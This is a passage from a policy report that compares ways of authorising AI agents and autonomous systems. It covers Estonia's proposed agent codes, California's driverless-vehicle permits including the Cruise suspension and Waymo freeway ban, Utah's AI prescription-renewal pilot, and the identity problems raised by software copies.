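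Cybernetica's argument is sound, although the company has a commercial interest in the question, since it developed the technology behind Smart-ID and could expect work from a similar tool for agents. The argument concerns both weak keys and broad authority, and narrow mandates would deal with the second. A thief who stole the key to an agent that could only prepare Mari's return would learn her income but could not submit anything. The danger is greatest if the register opens before services can enforce such limits, because users who want their agents to be useful will then be tempted to give them full authority.

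The government wants the code to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's, link the agent's actions to that person, and make them safe and controllable, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). A register can link an agent's actions to a person, but it distinguishes people from software only when the software uses its code, and it does nothing for safety without the credentials Ansper asks for and the mandates Ilves describes. The newspaper reports that supporters call the plan a bold step and critics call it a PR trick.

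Vahtras defends state regulation with the example of an agent that finds a cheap flight, chooses a seat and pays with the user's credit card. The risk is real, but the code would do little to reduce it, because a foreign airline has little reason to consult an Estonian register and will accept the card number whether or not the agent has a code. The enforced spending limit that South and colleagues recommend for such bookings would protect the traveller better. The code makes more sense for tax returns and prescriptions, where Estonian services already identify people by number and could reject an agent that lacked a mandate.

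Leaving out companies keeps the trial small, and a private person with one code is easier to follow than a corporation with thousands of agents. But businesses produce most of the reports and declarations that Michal mentioned in June. An Estonian firm that wanted an agent to do its taxes might ask its accountant to run the agent under her personal code. The register would then name an employee as the person behind the agent, even though her employer chose the software and benefited from the work. Poland's rule against supplying foreign workers to third parties is meant to prevent the same confusion.

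### Identity for the agent, or liability for its provider

A 2026 Chinese standard gives agents a unified identity and so records the agent itself, whereas Vahtras wants to record the person behind it. British regulators said in joint statements in October and November 2026 that existing law already binds those who offer agents, and they have not proposed a new identity.

The best argument for a common identity is that agents built by different companies need a way to check each other, for example when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's. A shared format saves each company from devising its own. Giving each agent its own identity also lets a faulty one be blocked while its owner's other agents keep running, which would not be possible if all of Mari's software shared a single code. Kotka identified the drawback. Software changes so often that a register of individual agents could be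 out of date within a day, and even an accurate entry is of little use to an injured customer unless it also leads to somebody who can pay.

The British position is to hold liable a person who can pay compensation. A firm that misleads customers breaks consumer law whether a salesman or a program wrote the message, and a firm that mishandles personal data cannot blame its software. A Canadian tribunal applied the same reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The tribunal needed no register or agent code, because the chatbot was on the airline's own website and its ownership was not in doubt.

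That last condition often fails when an agent acts for a customer. If Mari's agent cancels her health insurance by mistake at three in the morning, the insurer sees a valid request from Mari. She says she was asleep, but the insurer can't verify that. The company that built the agent may say her instruction was vague. Existing law can divide the loss among them, but only once somebody has established what happened. A separate code would at least show that software sent the request, and the mandate would show whether Mari had given it the power to cancel her insurance.

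Registration can also help before any harm occurs. An insurer that recognised an agent could ask Mari to confirm the cancellation herself. But companies could also use the code against users like her. A phone company that profits from customers who never compare prices might slow down or refuse agents that compare prices for them. Vahtras says people already use agents to check mobile phone plans. If services treat registered agents worse than people, users will keep lending agents their own logins, and the register won't capture the traffic it was meant to reveal. Parliament could prevent this by forbidding services to refuse a properly authorised agent without good reason.

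Existing law has the advantage of already applying to every agent, including those whose owners would never register them. It is weakest against small losses, which people rarely take to court, and against providers abroad. It is also slow, since a court may take a year to decide a case about an agent that repeats its mistake every minute.

A register can work alongside liability, and Britain's position does not rule out adding one later. For public services in Estonia, the extra evidence from a register is probably worth the cost of collecting it, because the numbering system and most of the mandates already exist and the main additional expense is the strong credential that Ansper wants. A country without a shared personal code would have to build far more to get the same benefit, and might do better to start by requiring providers to keep good records of what their agents do.

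A Polish governor examines a job before the worker starts it, but none of these approaches has an official check an agent in advance. California does this for driverless vehicles, which need a permit before they can carry passengers on public roads.

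## California's permits for driverless vehicles

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also licenses human drivers, decides whether the cars may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates private passenger transport, decides whether the company may charge people for rides. The software may drive only in places the state has approved in advance, and a named company is responsible for it.

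The DMV released a draft of its rewritten rules in August 2024, and the final version won approval on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*). The main changes set minimum test mileages, opened the state to heavy self-driving lorries, gave police a way to report a driverless car's traffic violations, and let the DMV restrict a company's operations without stopping them (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The CPUC's separate requirements stayed the same, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The CPUC is now reviewing them, and a proposed decision went out for comment in September (CPUC, *Track 1A Decision*, 2026).

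### Four permissions and the evidence for each

The company that makes the driving system applies for the DMV permit, even if it installs the system in another firm's cars. A company that wants to run a taxi service has to obtain the permissions in a set order.

| Permission | Agency | What the company may do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Test on public roads with a trained driver ready to take over | Trials under controlled conditions and a safety case |
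| Driverless testing | DMV | Test with nobody in the driver's seat, without charging fares | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver |
| Deployment | DMV | Offer the cars for public or commercial use | 50,000 miles of driverless testing |
| Driverless passenger service | CPUC | Charge passengers for rides | A DMV deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan |

Heavy lorries must complete 500,000 miles of testing at each stage. To test vehicles, a company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

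A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of death or injury. It covers equipment failures, the behaviour of the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations, and the DMV may ask outside experts to review it. Before deployment, the company also submits its record for the past year. For a driverless car, the record includes collisions, hard braking and every time a car got stuck in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it away.

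The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for invoices, 50,000 miles without a crash show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a system crashes less than about once every 17,000 miles. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least that safe. Fifty thousand miles can expose a system that does not work in the area at all, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for rarer dangers.

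Testing permits last two years, but under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a deployment permit remains valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. The DMV regularly receives data in place of a periodic renewal, including crash reports and quarterly figures for miles driven and cars stuck in traffic. This data can reveal a problem sooner than a review every three years, if the company reports honestly.

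The CPUC leaves road safety to the DMV and concentrates on the passenger. In its safety plan, a company explains how customers will find the right car, get in and out, and reach a member of staff during the ride. It also has to plan for a hostile person inside or outside the car and make these measures work for passengers with disabilities. The commissioners decide on the company's first application. CPUC staff can approve later changes, but only those within what the commissioners have already authorised.

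### The operational design domain

A driverless car's permission covers an operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours in which it may drive itself. The company proposes the domain in its application, and the DMV decides whether to approve it. For example, the first driverless passenger permit from the CPUC let Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, run 30 cars on selected streets in San Francisco at up to 30 miles an hour, between 10pm and 6am, according to TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE*. The cars could not carry passengers in heavy rain, heavy fog or snow.

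California requires a company to certify that its cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the approved area. Software can enforce this limit by comparing the car's position with a stored map and rejecting any route that crosses the boundary. The Polish logistics firm faced no such barrier when it moved Ana to another warehouse.

Limits on conditions are harder to enforce than limits on place. The company must list the conditions in which its cars cannot drive themselves reliably, such as snow, black ice or construction zones, and explain how a car will respond, which might be by pulling over or asking a remote member of staff for help. But the car first has to recognise the condition, and unlike the boundary of San Francisco, conditions can change at short notice. A road crew might close a lane an hour before the car arrives, and a car that misreads the cones may enter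 an area its permit excludes.

Since July 2026, local emergency officials have also been able to close an area temporarily without a permit amendment. If a fire chief sends a company the location of a burning building, the company has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official decides how long the closure lasts. The company must have the technical connection ready in advance.

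To enlarge the domain permanently, the company needs the DMV's approval first. This applies if it wants to:

- drive in a new area or on a new type of road;
- raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour;
- change the days or hours of operation;
- remove a restricted condition;
- add a new make or model of vehicle;
- change the level of automation.

The company pays $3,275, updates its safety case and, for a light vehicle, must have tested for at least 25,000 miles throughout the proposed domain. This is half the original mileage requirement, so the trust a company earns in one city reduces the testing required in the next, but it does not replace local evidence.

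Software updates are not on the list, so the company can install a new version in every car without applying again, as long as the update makes none of the listed changes and adds no undisclosed self-driving function. Applications for testing permits do record the software version in each car.

### How Waymo's permission grew

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has expanded its domain several times. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the dates.

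| Area or vehicle | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

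Waymo's latest expansion added San Diego and Sacramento (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). The CPUC approved it 266 days after the DMV did, compared with 50 and 63 days for the previous two expansions. Waymo itself waited until late January to file its new passenger safety plan. In May, CPUC staff asked how Waymo kept children from riding alone and how it protected passengers during a major disruption. Waymo answered within two weeks, and the CPUC approved the expansion three months later.

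San Diego's public transport agency objected because it feared that Waymo cars would stop on its trolley tracks or block its buses, and it cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted cities to have a say in whether driverless taxis could operate there. CPUC staff ruled that none of this was a valid ground for protest. They said that the DMV was responsible for the cars' safety on the road and had already approved them, and that local control was a question for the commission's general rules.

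This division spares each agency from repeating the other's work, but it can leave objectors with no agency able to address their concerns. The company must notify local authorities of the roads and hours it plans to use, and the DMV must give public notice at least 30 days before it approves an application for driverless cars. Neither step gives a city a veto. San Diego's elected council cannot keep Waymo's cars out of the city, although its fire department can temporarily clear them from a street. A Polish county, by contrast, can close an occupation to new foreign workers if the governor agrees.

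### The Cruise suspension

At about 9.30pm on 2 October 2023, an unidentified vehicle struck a pedestrian on a crossing near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over them before it stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. It travelled about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour, and stopped again. This account comes from the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

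Cruise met the DMV and the state's highway police the next day and showed them video from the car's cameras. The video ended at the first stop. According to the DMV, nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again, and the DMV found out only from another government agency. The DMV asked for the rest of the footage, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's deployment permit with immediate effect on 24 October.

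The DMV gave two grounds, either of which would have been enough under the rules of the time. One was that the vehicles were not safe for public operation. The DMV focused on the car's attempt to pull over and did not blame it for the first impact, which a human driver had set in motion. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after an incident, and companies must explain to the DMV how a failing car will do so where practicable. But this car did so with a person underneath, which suggested to the DMV that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians.

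The other ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV wrote that Cruise's omission of the car's second movement had hindered the agency's ability to judge the safety of the vehicles. This matters because the DMV depends on the company for most of its evidence. If the other agency had not told the DMV about that movement, officials would have judged the car only on the part of the crash in which it braked.

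The suspension covered every Cruise car in commercial service, and police could impound any that continued to operate. If one human driver drags a pedestrian, other drivers keep their licences, because the incident is little evidence of how they would behave. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, so one car's failure is evidence against all of them. In a parallel order, the California DMV also stopped all of Cruise's driverless test cars. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, according to TipRanks' *California DMV suspends driverless testing permit for Cruise, Bloomberg says*, so it could still work on a fix on public roads.

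Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold within 21 days, but the suspension would stay in effect in the meantime. To get its permit back, the company had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no date for the suspension to end.

Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service in California. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. It did not cite the suspension, but Waymo had spent more than a year expanding its service, including into Los Angeles, while Cruise could not carry passengers in California without a driver.

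The 2026 rules require a deployed car to have a recorder that stores sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The rules don't require the recorder to store data from after the collision, which is when the movement that Cruise failed to disclose took place. The DMV can demand video and a full account of an incident, and can suspend a company that does not respond, but it has to know what to ask for. Requiring the recorder to run until the car's final stop would fill this gap.

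### A narrower penalty for Waymo

The DMV now has more options than it used against Cruise. It can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the car. It must ordinarily give 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit. To impose an immediate restriction or suspension on safety grounds, it must find an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood that someone could suffer a severe injury before an investigation is complete.

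On 11 November 2026, the DMV used this power to bar Waymo from every freeway in the state (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026; Price, *California DMV boots Waymo robotaxis off state freeways after string of incidents*, 2026). Waymo's cars had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo mentioned recent encounters on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The order applied to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits but still allowed its cars on city streets.

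The restriction replaced a limit that the cars had to recognise with one that is easy to enforce by removing freeways from their map. Telling Waymo to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones would have been narrower, but it would have relied on the cars' ability to recognise those zones, which had just failed. The broader restriction also keeps Waymo off the many miles of freeway with no construction, so its passengers have slower journeys.

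Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Three of the five, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, are outside California and so beyond the DMV's authority. But if Waymo had kept driving on freeways in Phoenix, it would have had to explain why its cars were safer there than on freeways in Los Angeles.

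### What would work without a car

Driverless-car software is one of the easiest kinds of software to license, because the car has a number plate and does one job, and traffic law already distinguishes good driving from bad. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car run a red light can issue the company a notice of noncompliance, which it must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. By contrast, an AI agent that handles invoices can pay a forged bill without any official seeing it, and the error may come to light only when an accountant checks the books.

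California's system can't be copied directly for AI agents. Limiting where a car can drive also limits where it can do harm, because a car can only hit things near it. An agent running on a computer in Warsaw can move money in Singapore, so restricting the computer's location would achieve little. Test mileage is also a weaker model for agents with broad jobs, since processing 50,000 invoices correctly is poor evidence that an agent can negotiate a contract.

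The power to stop every copy at once could also apply to AI agents that aren't vehicles. If the invoice agent had a fault that let through a certain kind of forged PDF, every firm using that version would be exposed, and withdrawing one firm's permission would protect only that firm. To stop every copy, a regulator would need a permission that also names the developer. The DMV could reach developer and operator with one order because Waymo and Cruise built their systems and ran their own taxi services, whereas the invoice agent's developer and operator are separate companies.

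Suspending a permit would also hurt operators who had done nothing wrong. California already addresses this problem for self-driving cars sold to the public. The maker must tell buyers that the self-driving function depends on the maker's permit, and must notify owners if the DMV suspends it. Owners can still drive the car themselves if it has a steering wheel. A firm that had dismissed its invoice clerks might have nobody to take over from a suspended agent, so an authority that licensed agents should require operators to have a way of working without them. It should also restrict an agent rather than suspend it where a restriction would remove the danger, for instance by letting the agent draft invoices but not pay them.

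California's rules on evidence would also suit an AI agent that gained new duties step by step. A company has to test its vehicles in new conditions before it can operate in them, and it can lose its permit for hiding what happened as well as for causing harm. Similarly, an authority could require an agent that had handled only Polish invoices to complete a trial on foreign ones before taking them on, and could demand the complete record of the agent's actions after a serious error.

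The November restriction suggests that when software has failed to recognise a danger, a regulator should fall back on a limit that another system can check. For an agent that pays invoices, that could be a list of approved payees held by the bank. Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions under an agreement with the state, which offers a test of how far such limits can go.

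## Utah's agreement on AI prescription renewals

Doctronic, an American health technology company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. A patient whose prescription has run out answers questions online, and the system decides whether a renewal is appropriate. State officials announced the scheme on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, promising better care and lower costs. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Both sides signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

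Utah's agreement may be the closest thing to a tied work permit that any government has given an AI system. It covers one company, one task and one state for 12 months.

### How Utah set its rules aside

In Utah, as in other American states, only licensed professionals may prescribe. Utah's AI office used a power under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) to relax particular rules for one company for a limited time, without licensing the software or changing the law on who may prescribe. The state calls this regulatory mitigation. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rules must also agree. In this case, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

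The division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or for breaking certain rules on remote care, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The promise covers only the company's renewal service, and Doctronic cannot transfer it without the AI office's written consent.

All other laws still apply. Federal law also reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The scheme therefore depends partly on federal officials continuing not to intervene.

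The 12 months ended in October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, although the AI office now gives the maximum as two. Any extension needs a new decision. Neither an extension nor a closure appeared to be public in early December.

### What the system may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI office has since removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them. The list excludes injections and controlled substances such as opioids.

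The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

A pharmacy's computer could check most of these limits without any medical knowledge. But a drug's presence on the list does not make renewing it safe. The list includes ketorolac, a painkiller whose tablets carry a US warning against use for more than five days. The system has to apply medical guidelines to recognise that a 30-day renewal would be a mistake.

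### From the patient's request to the pharmacy

A patient in Utah who has run out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, must prove their identity before asking for more. An outside company that meets a NIST standard for remote checks verifies it. The patient then photographs their pill bottle, and the system compares the name on the label with the patient's own.

Next, the system looks Ruth up in Surescripts, a national network that carries electronic prescriptions. If her doctor has recently changed the dose, it sends the case to a human doctor. Otherwise it asks her why she takes lisinopril, whether it works, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the necessary blood tests. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Ruth can also ask for a doctor at any point.

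The agreement covers only Utah residents and pharmacists licensed in Utah. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* adds that both the patient and the pharmacy must be in the state. The permission is therefore tied to the place where Ruth gets her medicine, regardless of where the software runs. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

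### Three stages of review

Doctronic's doctors check the system's decisions less closely as it handles more cases.

| Stage | Patients, under the original agreement | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

The AI office later tightened the first stage. Doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can move to the next stage, and the office must approve the move. Under the old rule, 240 renewals of blood pressure tablets and ten of antidepressants would have been enough to move both groups on. If the office uses the agreement's nine drug classes as its groups, doctors will have to check 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list leaves the first stage.

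Even if 250 renewals in a row were correct, the 3/*n* rule would imply only that the error rate is probably below 1.2 per cent. That would be weak reassurance for a blood thinner, because a rare mistake can kill. The second stage adds more cases, but a doctor may not find an error at that stage until after the patient has taken the drug.

The original agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no minimum. Utah was more specific with Nolla Health, whose AI system treats acne. Before Nolla can reduce its advance checks, doctors must agree with the system at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases, and the system must not have missed any situation in which its rules require it to stop.

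### Who answers for a mistake

Doctronic is responsible for running and monitoring the system, and must cover any claims against the AI office or the division that arise from its work. Patients keep their right to sue. Each prescription names a licensed doctor, whom the AI office describes as an accountable practitioner behind every order.

The agreement weakens that accountability. The division, which can take away a medical licence, promises not to discipline a doctor who relied on the system if the doctor was only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. In the later stages, the name on a prescription may therefore belong to a doctor who never looked at the case and whose licence is not at risk, although the patient could still sue.

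The agreement has no insurance clause. The AI office asks for an insurance policy during the application, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. The office now states that companies must either hold malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Self-insurance protects a patient only if the company has enough money to pay. California sets a firmer requirement of $5 million for testing driverless cars.

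Every month Doctronic reports how many renewals its system accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and what patients complained about. The agreement also requires it to report any harm it learns of, but sets no deadline. In the newer pilots for acne and physical therapy, companies must report a severe event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case.

Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The ordinary rules would then apply again, and Doctronic would need a human prescriber for each renewal. A Polish governor, by contrast, can revoke a permit only on grounds listed in the Act. Utah can act faster because Doctronic has no right to the arrangement, but patients who rely on it would have to find a doctor.

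### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own doctors had reviewed the cases and describes the sample as small. The published accounts give percentages but not the number of cases.

The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed 91 per cent of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97 per cent of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal appropriate.

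For every 1,000 requests, that means roughly the following:

- The system recommended 720 renewals, and the first doctor accepted 655 of them.
- In the other 65, the second doctor sided with the system about 43 times.
- In the remaining 22, neither doctor was ready to renew.
- The system referred 280 requests to a doctor, who considered about 87 of those referrals overcautious.

*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable", but the 97 per cent figure overstates the system's performance. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. The 91 per cent figure is a better guide to what would happen with less supervision, because in the second stage all 65 renewals that the first doctor questioned would reach the pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

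Most of those disagreements may matter little. Doctronic rated the risk in its disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst, and about three months after the launch, the AI office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had told it of a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have good evidence that patients benefited.

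Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that state officials had also cited more than 99 per cent agreement with doctors. Doctronic's application gives a similar figure, from a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which treatment plans matched in 99.2 per cent of cases. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug that somebody has taken for years, so the results from Utah are more relevant.

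Seven months after the launch, Doctronic's doctors were still checking every renewal in advance, so the pilot had not yet tested how the system performs without that check.

### Objections from doctors and pharmacists

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the agreement only after it had taken effect. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or check for side effects and new drug interactions. State officials refused in their *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointing out that they could change or cancel the pilot. They have since set up a working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals.

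The American College of Physicians (ACP) made the strongest point about the evidence, arguing in a joint letter that agreement between the system and its reviewers does not by itself show that the system is safe to work alone. In Utah the reviewers judged each case on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask Ruth about dizziness, a doctor reading her answers could approve the renewal, and that would count as agreement. To find such errors, somebody would have to follow up patients or examine a sample of them independently.

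Pharmacists object that the system cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can (comment in the trade magazine Drug Topics, 2026). The AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) partly answers this by pointing out that ordinary renewals often receive only limited review and that pharmacists already extend some prescriptions. A doctor who renews Ruth's tablets without seeing her doesn't measure her blood pressure either, but her regular doctor can see in her medical record that her last reading was high. The state has since told the licensing board that it improved the pilot's requirements on health records.

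Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted product without the scrutiny it first received. The state later had the user terms revised to clarify liability, and it lists Mello among its advisers.

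The permitted uses of AI have grown. In March, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI might soon prescribe for strep throat and urinary infections. In October, Utah approved three more pilots, one of which covers first prescriptions for acne, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually run without human review. However, each had its own approval, and the state brought in outside evaluators at the same time, as Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Mello's warning applies more directly to the Doctronic agreement, because the AI office's director can amend its protocol in writing after consulting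 the licensing division.

### A residency for software

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). He does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards like those for doctors, who train and sit examinations for years. State officials have considered a similar path. One option in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides is a "digital residency", in which the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training and the state would then monitor its supervised work. A residency is the period in which new American doctors practise under supervision.

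As in a medical residency, Utah's three stages start with a check before each decision, and the checks become lighter later. Progress through the stages depends on reviewed cases, rather than on time as with the EU Blue Card.

The comparison with medical trainees is weaker on who judges performance. Doctronic's own doctors assess its system, and the company saves their time if the system passes. A hospital also has an interest in its trainees' success, but trainees must pass national examinations set by others before they can practise independently. The independent evaluation that Utah has begun could serve the same purpose, provided that the evaluators see the original cases and can delay the move to the next stage.

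A doctor who handles heart failure well has probably learned habits that help with diabetes, but an AI system's success with one class of drugs is less reliable evidence about how it will handle another. Utah's decision to count each group of drugs separately is therefore sensible, even though a resident wouldn't have to start again for each group.

### Why this role is easier to define than office work

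Prescription renewal suits a narrow permission because the drugs are on a closed list and the system makes only one type of decision about them. A human professional has already chosen the drug and the dose. Doctors also have guidelines for renewals, which a reviewer can use to judge the system's decisions. The system can refer uncertain cases to a doctor, which usually causes only a short delay.

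A general office agent has none of this. If a manager asks it to organise a sales conference, it may have to choose a hotel, negotiate a contract, invite customers and answer their complaints. Nobody can list every acceptable action in advance, and two experienced managers might disagree about many of them. Restricting the agent's access to files and accounts would help, but it would not define the agent's job.

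An operator can imitate Utah by authorising an agent to do a small part of a larger job. For example, a firm could let an agent renew software subscriptions from a fixed list of suppliers, at the same price and for the same number of users, if a manager had approved the original purchase. The agent would refer any change to a person. That permission would be nearly as clear as Doctronic's, but it would not cover most of the office's work.

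## How software differs from a worker: copies, updates, location and sanctions

A doctor who renews a patient's blood pressure tablets is one person with one licence to lose. Software that does the same job can run as thousands of copies, change overnight, and act in one country from a computer in another. Fines and disciplinary hearings give it no reason to be careful. A government or firm that models AI permissions on work permits has to adjust for each of these differences.

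### One permission, a thousand copies

Ana can unload lorries at one warehouse at a time. If her employer wanted 1,000 workers like her, it would need 1,000 permits, and the governor could ask how a firm of its size would use them. The firm with the invoice agent could start 1,000 copies on the last afternoon of the month and delete them by evening. Engineers call each running copy an instance. Zhou and Zhang point out that instances that share a model can still have different identities and permissions. For example, one might read invoices for the head office while another drafts payments for a subsidiary.

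A permit for software could name the model, the system that an operator has set up around it, or the individual instance.

| What the permit names | Example | What it helps an official do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model behind the invoice agent | Find every product that may share a fault | The operator, its instructions and the tools it chose |
| System | The invoice agent as the Warsaw firm has set it up | Judge one job and hold one operator to it | Which copy made a mistake |
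| Instance | The copy that handled one batch of invoices on 30 November | Trace a single action | Any chance to assess it first, because it may exist for only minutes |

*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that links to information about the system. The paper compares this to the identifier of a particular Boeing 747, which can also lead to information about other 747s. If an inspector finds a cracked part in one aircraft, the authorities can check or ground the others of that type. An instance's identifier could likewise lead an investigator to the system, its operator and its model.

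The system is the best unit for the permit because it comes closest to a worker in a job, with one operator, one purpose and one set of tools. The permit should also name the model, so that a regulator can stop every copy of a faulty one, as California can with driverless cars. No official needs to approve each instance. The operator's software can number the instances automatically and record the number beside each action.

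A number alone proves little, and neither does an ordinary access token, because any program that has a copy can send it. An operator could hand one token to 1,000 instances, and the storage company's records would show a single busy agent. Binding the token to a cryptographic key makes this harder. OAuth has had a standard for it, called DPoP, since 2023, and it works as follows:

1. The instance creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and can show the public key to anyone.
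2. The authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. With every request, the instance uses its private key to sign a short message that contains the address it is contacting, the time and a number it has never used before.
4. The service checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the public key matches the fingerprint in the token.

A thief who copies the token cannot sign new messages without the private key. Resending an old signed message also fails if the service checks the time and rejects repeated numbers.

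A private key is data, so an operator can copy it along with the instance that uses it, and both copies would then present the same proof of identity to a service. A security chip can hold a key that nobody can export, but several instances on one computer could still use the same chip. A passport avoids this problem because two people rarely share a face, but software has no equivalent of a face.

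The usual remedy is for the platform that runs the instances to give each one its own identity when it starts. South describes this as a workload identifier, which confirms the software's identity separately from any check on the user. The service then has to trust the platform, much as a Polish governor trusts an employer to report which foreigners came to work. A cloud company that runs the agent for the firm would be a more reliable source than the firm, because it has less to gain from hiding copies.

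Copies also complicate spending limits. Suppose the invoice agent may pay €10,000 a day and has €1,000 left. If two instances check the balance at the same moment, both read €1,000 and each pays a supplier that amount. The agent has exceeded its limit, although both instances followed the rule. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that tracks budgets and rejects forbidden combinations of actions, but its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time. The bank could meet that condition by reserving the money for the first instance before answering the second, though some payments would take slightly longer.

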